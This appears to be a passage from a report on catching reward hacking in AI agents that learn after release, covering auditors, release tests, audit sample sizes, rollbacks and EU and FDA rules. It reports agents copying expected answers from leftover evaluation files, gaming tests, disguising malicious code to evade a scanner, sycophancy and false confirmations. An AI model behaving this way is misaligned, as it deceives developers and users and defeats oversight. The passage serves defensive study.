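The auditor is more selective. Beigi and colleagues first trained one model, the hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means. They trained a second, the auditor, to recognise the hacker's answers from the activity inside the reward model. In the main training run, they then multiplied each reward by a power of A, the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer was genuine:

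adjusted reward = reward × A^γ.

A larger γ makes the auditor stricter. In a separate run on programming tasks, the auditor reduced the share of solutions that gamed the tests from 56.9% to 18.4%, while the drift penalty reduced it to 43.7%.

If rewards can be negative, the formula needs care, because multiplying a reward of −1 by a number near zero almost cancels the penalty. A bad answer could then avoid most of its penalty, much as Composer avoided penalties by making broken tool calls. The auditor learned from examples that the researchers had checked against known answers, and it was not updated afterwards. A product whose users and tasks keep changing would need new examples and someone to check them.

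Even if each update is limited, small changes can add up to a large one, as in the example of sycophancy growing in five small steps. To catch a gradual change, the developer could keep running a frozen copy of the agent on a small share of tasks and compare each new version with it, much as the car maker did in Zhang's study.

### Tests before each release

A release gate is a set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before it reaches users. Cursor runs such tests every few hours. A gate can stop a version that has become worse at something the developer measures, whatever kind of hack caused the decline. It misses problems the developer forgot to measure, such as sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025.

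The most useful measures are ones that the agent has never trained on. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger of training on a monitor with the example of an agent that sends malicious code. A scanner might catch the code at first, but if the scanner's verdicts become part of the reward, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. The developer would then get no warning of the malicious code. If a held-out test reveals a hack, finding and repairing the fault in the reward is safer than adding the test's score to the reward.

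A test also has to be out of the agent's reach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that had file tools and a workspace still holding the results of earlier evaluations. The agents listed the folder, opened the old results and copied the expected answer. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract-analysis cases. The same skill scored 68.1% once the files were deleted and the tools removed. Across six sets of tests, the true scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%, but every run that used the exploit scored 100%.

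Even a secret test becomes less reliable the more often it is used to choose checkpoints. Suppose a developer tests 30 checkpoints that are all equally good, and chance moves each score up or down by about one point (one standard deviation). The best of the 30 will look about two points better than average. If the developer always releases the top scorer and continues training from it, it selects for whatever raises the test score, including behavior that exploits faults in the test. At Cursor's pace, 30 checkpoints take less than a week. The developer therefore has to replace some of the test cases regularly, ideally with recent work that experts have checked.

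### How many cases to audit

Automated tests can only look for faults that someone has thought of. In a random audit, an expert reads complete cases, including the tool calls that the user never saw, and can notice something unexpected. But a random audit may miss rare faults. In the experiment with simulated users, the model harmed only the 2% who rewarded it for doing so.

If a share f of cases reveals the behaviour, an audit of n random cases misses it completely with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

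n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

With f at 2%, the answer is 149 cases. That assumes one conversation from each of 149 users, a model that misbehaves in every conversation with an affected user, and an auditor who always recognises it. Weaker assumptions raise the number quickly:

| Situation | Share of cases that reveal it | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always present for affected users, always recognised | 2% | 149 |
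| Always present, recognised half the time | 1% | 299 |
| Present in one conversation in ten, always recognised | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Present in one in ten, recognised half the time | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reading 149 cases at ten minutes each takes about 25 hours. A company that released a new version every five hours would need five people reading without a break. Auditing continuously is more realistic, but it means accepting that a bad version may be in use for several days before anyone finds out.

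One strange case can also look like an accident, while at least five would suggest a pattern. The auditor needs about 460 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing that many, even under the best assumptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has raised the rate from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to audit about 3,800 cases from each version.

A developer who knows where to look can check fewer conversations. If the behaviour affects 20% of users whose notes describe them as dependent on the chatbot, 14 of their conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the model in that experiment could also use a favourite colour as its clue, and no auditor would think to sample by colour. A sensible audit therefore includes some cases from groups that seem vulnerable and some drawn at random from all users.

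An audit that finds no problems can also miss a lot of harm. After 149 cases without a problem, the true rate could still be close to 2%, or 20,000 of a product's million users.

### Waiting for the outcome, and going back

If the firm scores the invoice agent's work again after three months, when it knows which goods arrived, false entries no longer raise the agent's score. Delayed scoring works best against agents that hide failures, such as the booking assistant that gave false confirmations. It misses harm that nobody connects to the agent, and the scores arrive too late for a model that trains on fresh data every few hours.

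Rewards based on outcomes can also be gamed. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision, and based their approval of the rewritten application on the result. The agent went back to hiding the nationality in the application's tone, because this led the frozen copy to make the rewarded decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks sensible before its outcome is known. To reduce sycophancy, other researchers have proposed the opposite, showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it.

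Both can be right because the hacks differ. Sycophancy takes one step, and a rater who knows the consequences can more easily recognize it. In the loan experiment, the agent produced the good outcome by forbidden means, so rewarding the outcome also rewarded the means.

A firm can avoid the conflict by using late outcomes to check its raters rather than to train the agent. Suppose the clerk gave 200 batches a thumbs-up, and the accounts later show that 30 of them included a payment for goods that never came. The firm then knows that the clerk's approval was wrong for at least 15% of those batches, and can change how the clerk reviews them. It should follow up a random sample of batches, since suppliers who were paid by mistake are unlikely to complain.

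When a check finds a hack, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the agent learned it, as Anthropic did after its model began writing notes to a reviewer. This works against any kind of hack, as long as such a checkpoint still exists. But if the developer keeps the same reward and data, the agent will probably learn the hack again.

Rolling back to last week's weights also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as making ten payments. A company can limit the damage by giving each new version to a few users first. If a behaviour affects 2% of a million users, a full release exposes 20,000 people to it. A release to 1% of users exposes only 200 and still supplies more than enough data for an audit of 149 conversations. For irreversible actions such as payments, the company can also require a person's approval until the version has passed its audit.

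### Rules for systems that change after release

Regulators have had to decide when a system that keeps learning becomes a new product that needs a new review. The European Union's AI Act deals with this for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and assessing people's credit. Most coding assistants and customer-service agents are not classed as high-risk.

Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. For example, a lending system that refuses everyone from one district gets no repayment data from that district to correct its decisions. The article doesn't mention reward hacking, and an agent that learns to please the people who rate it might or might not count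 as biased.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes through learning are exempt if the developer planned them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A reward hack is unlikely to be among the planned changes, so it shouldn't be exempt. But it will lead to a new assessment only if someone notices that the system has changed in a way the developer didn't plan.

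These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

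A firm could write such a plan for its invoice agent even though no law requires it. The plan might allow the agent to get better at matching invoices with orders, but not to change who can authorise a payment. It could also set a limit in advance. For example, if the agent normally reports 10% of invoices as mismatched and the share drops below 5% over a month, the firm would stop the updates until a person finds out why. The suppliers may have become more careful, or the agent may have learned to mark bad invoices as done.

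In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An agent that learns on the job has no natural end to its training when the developer could make that argument, and evidence about today's checkpoint may not hold for next week's. The developer would have to make the case for the whole learning process, including how long a harmful habit could spread before an audit found it and how much damage it could do in that time.
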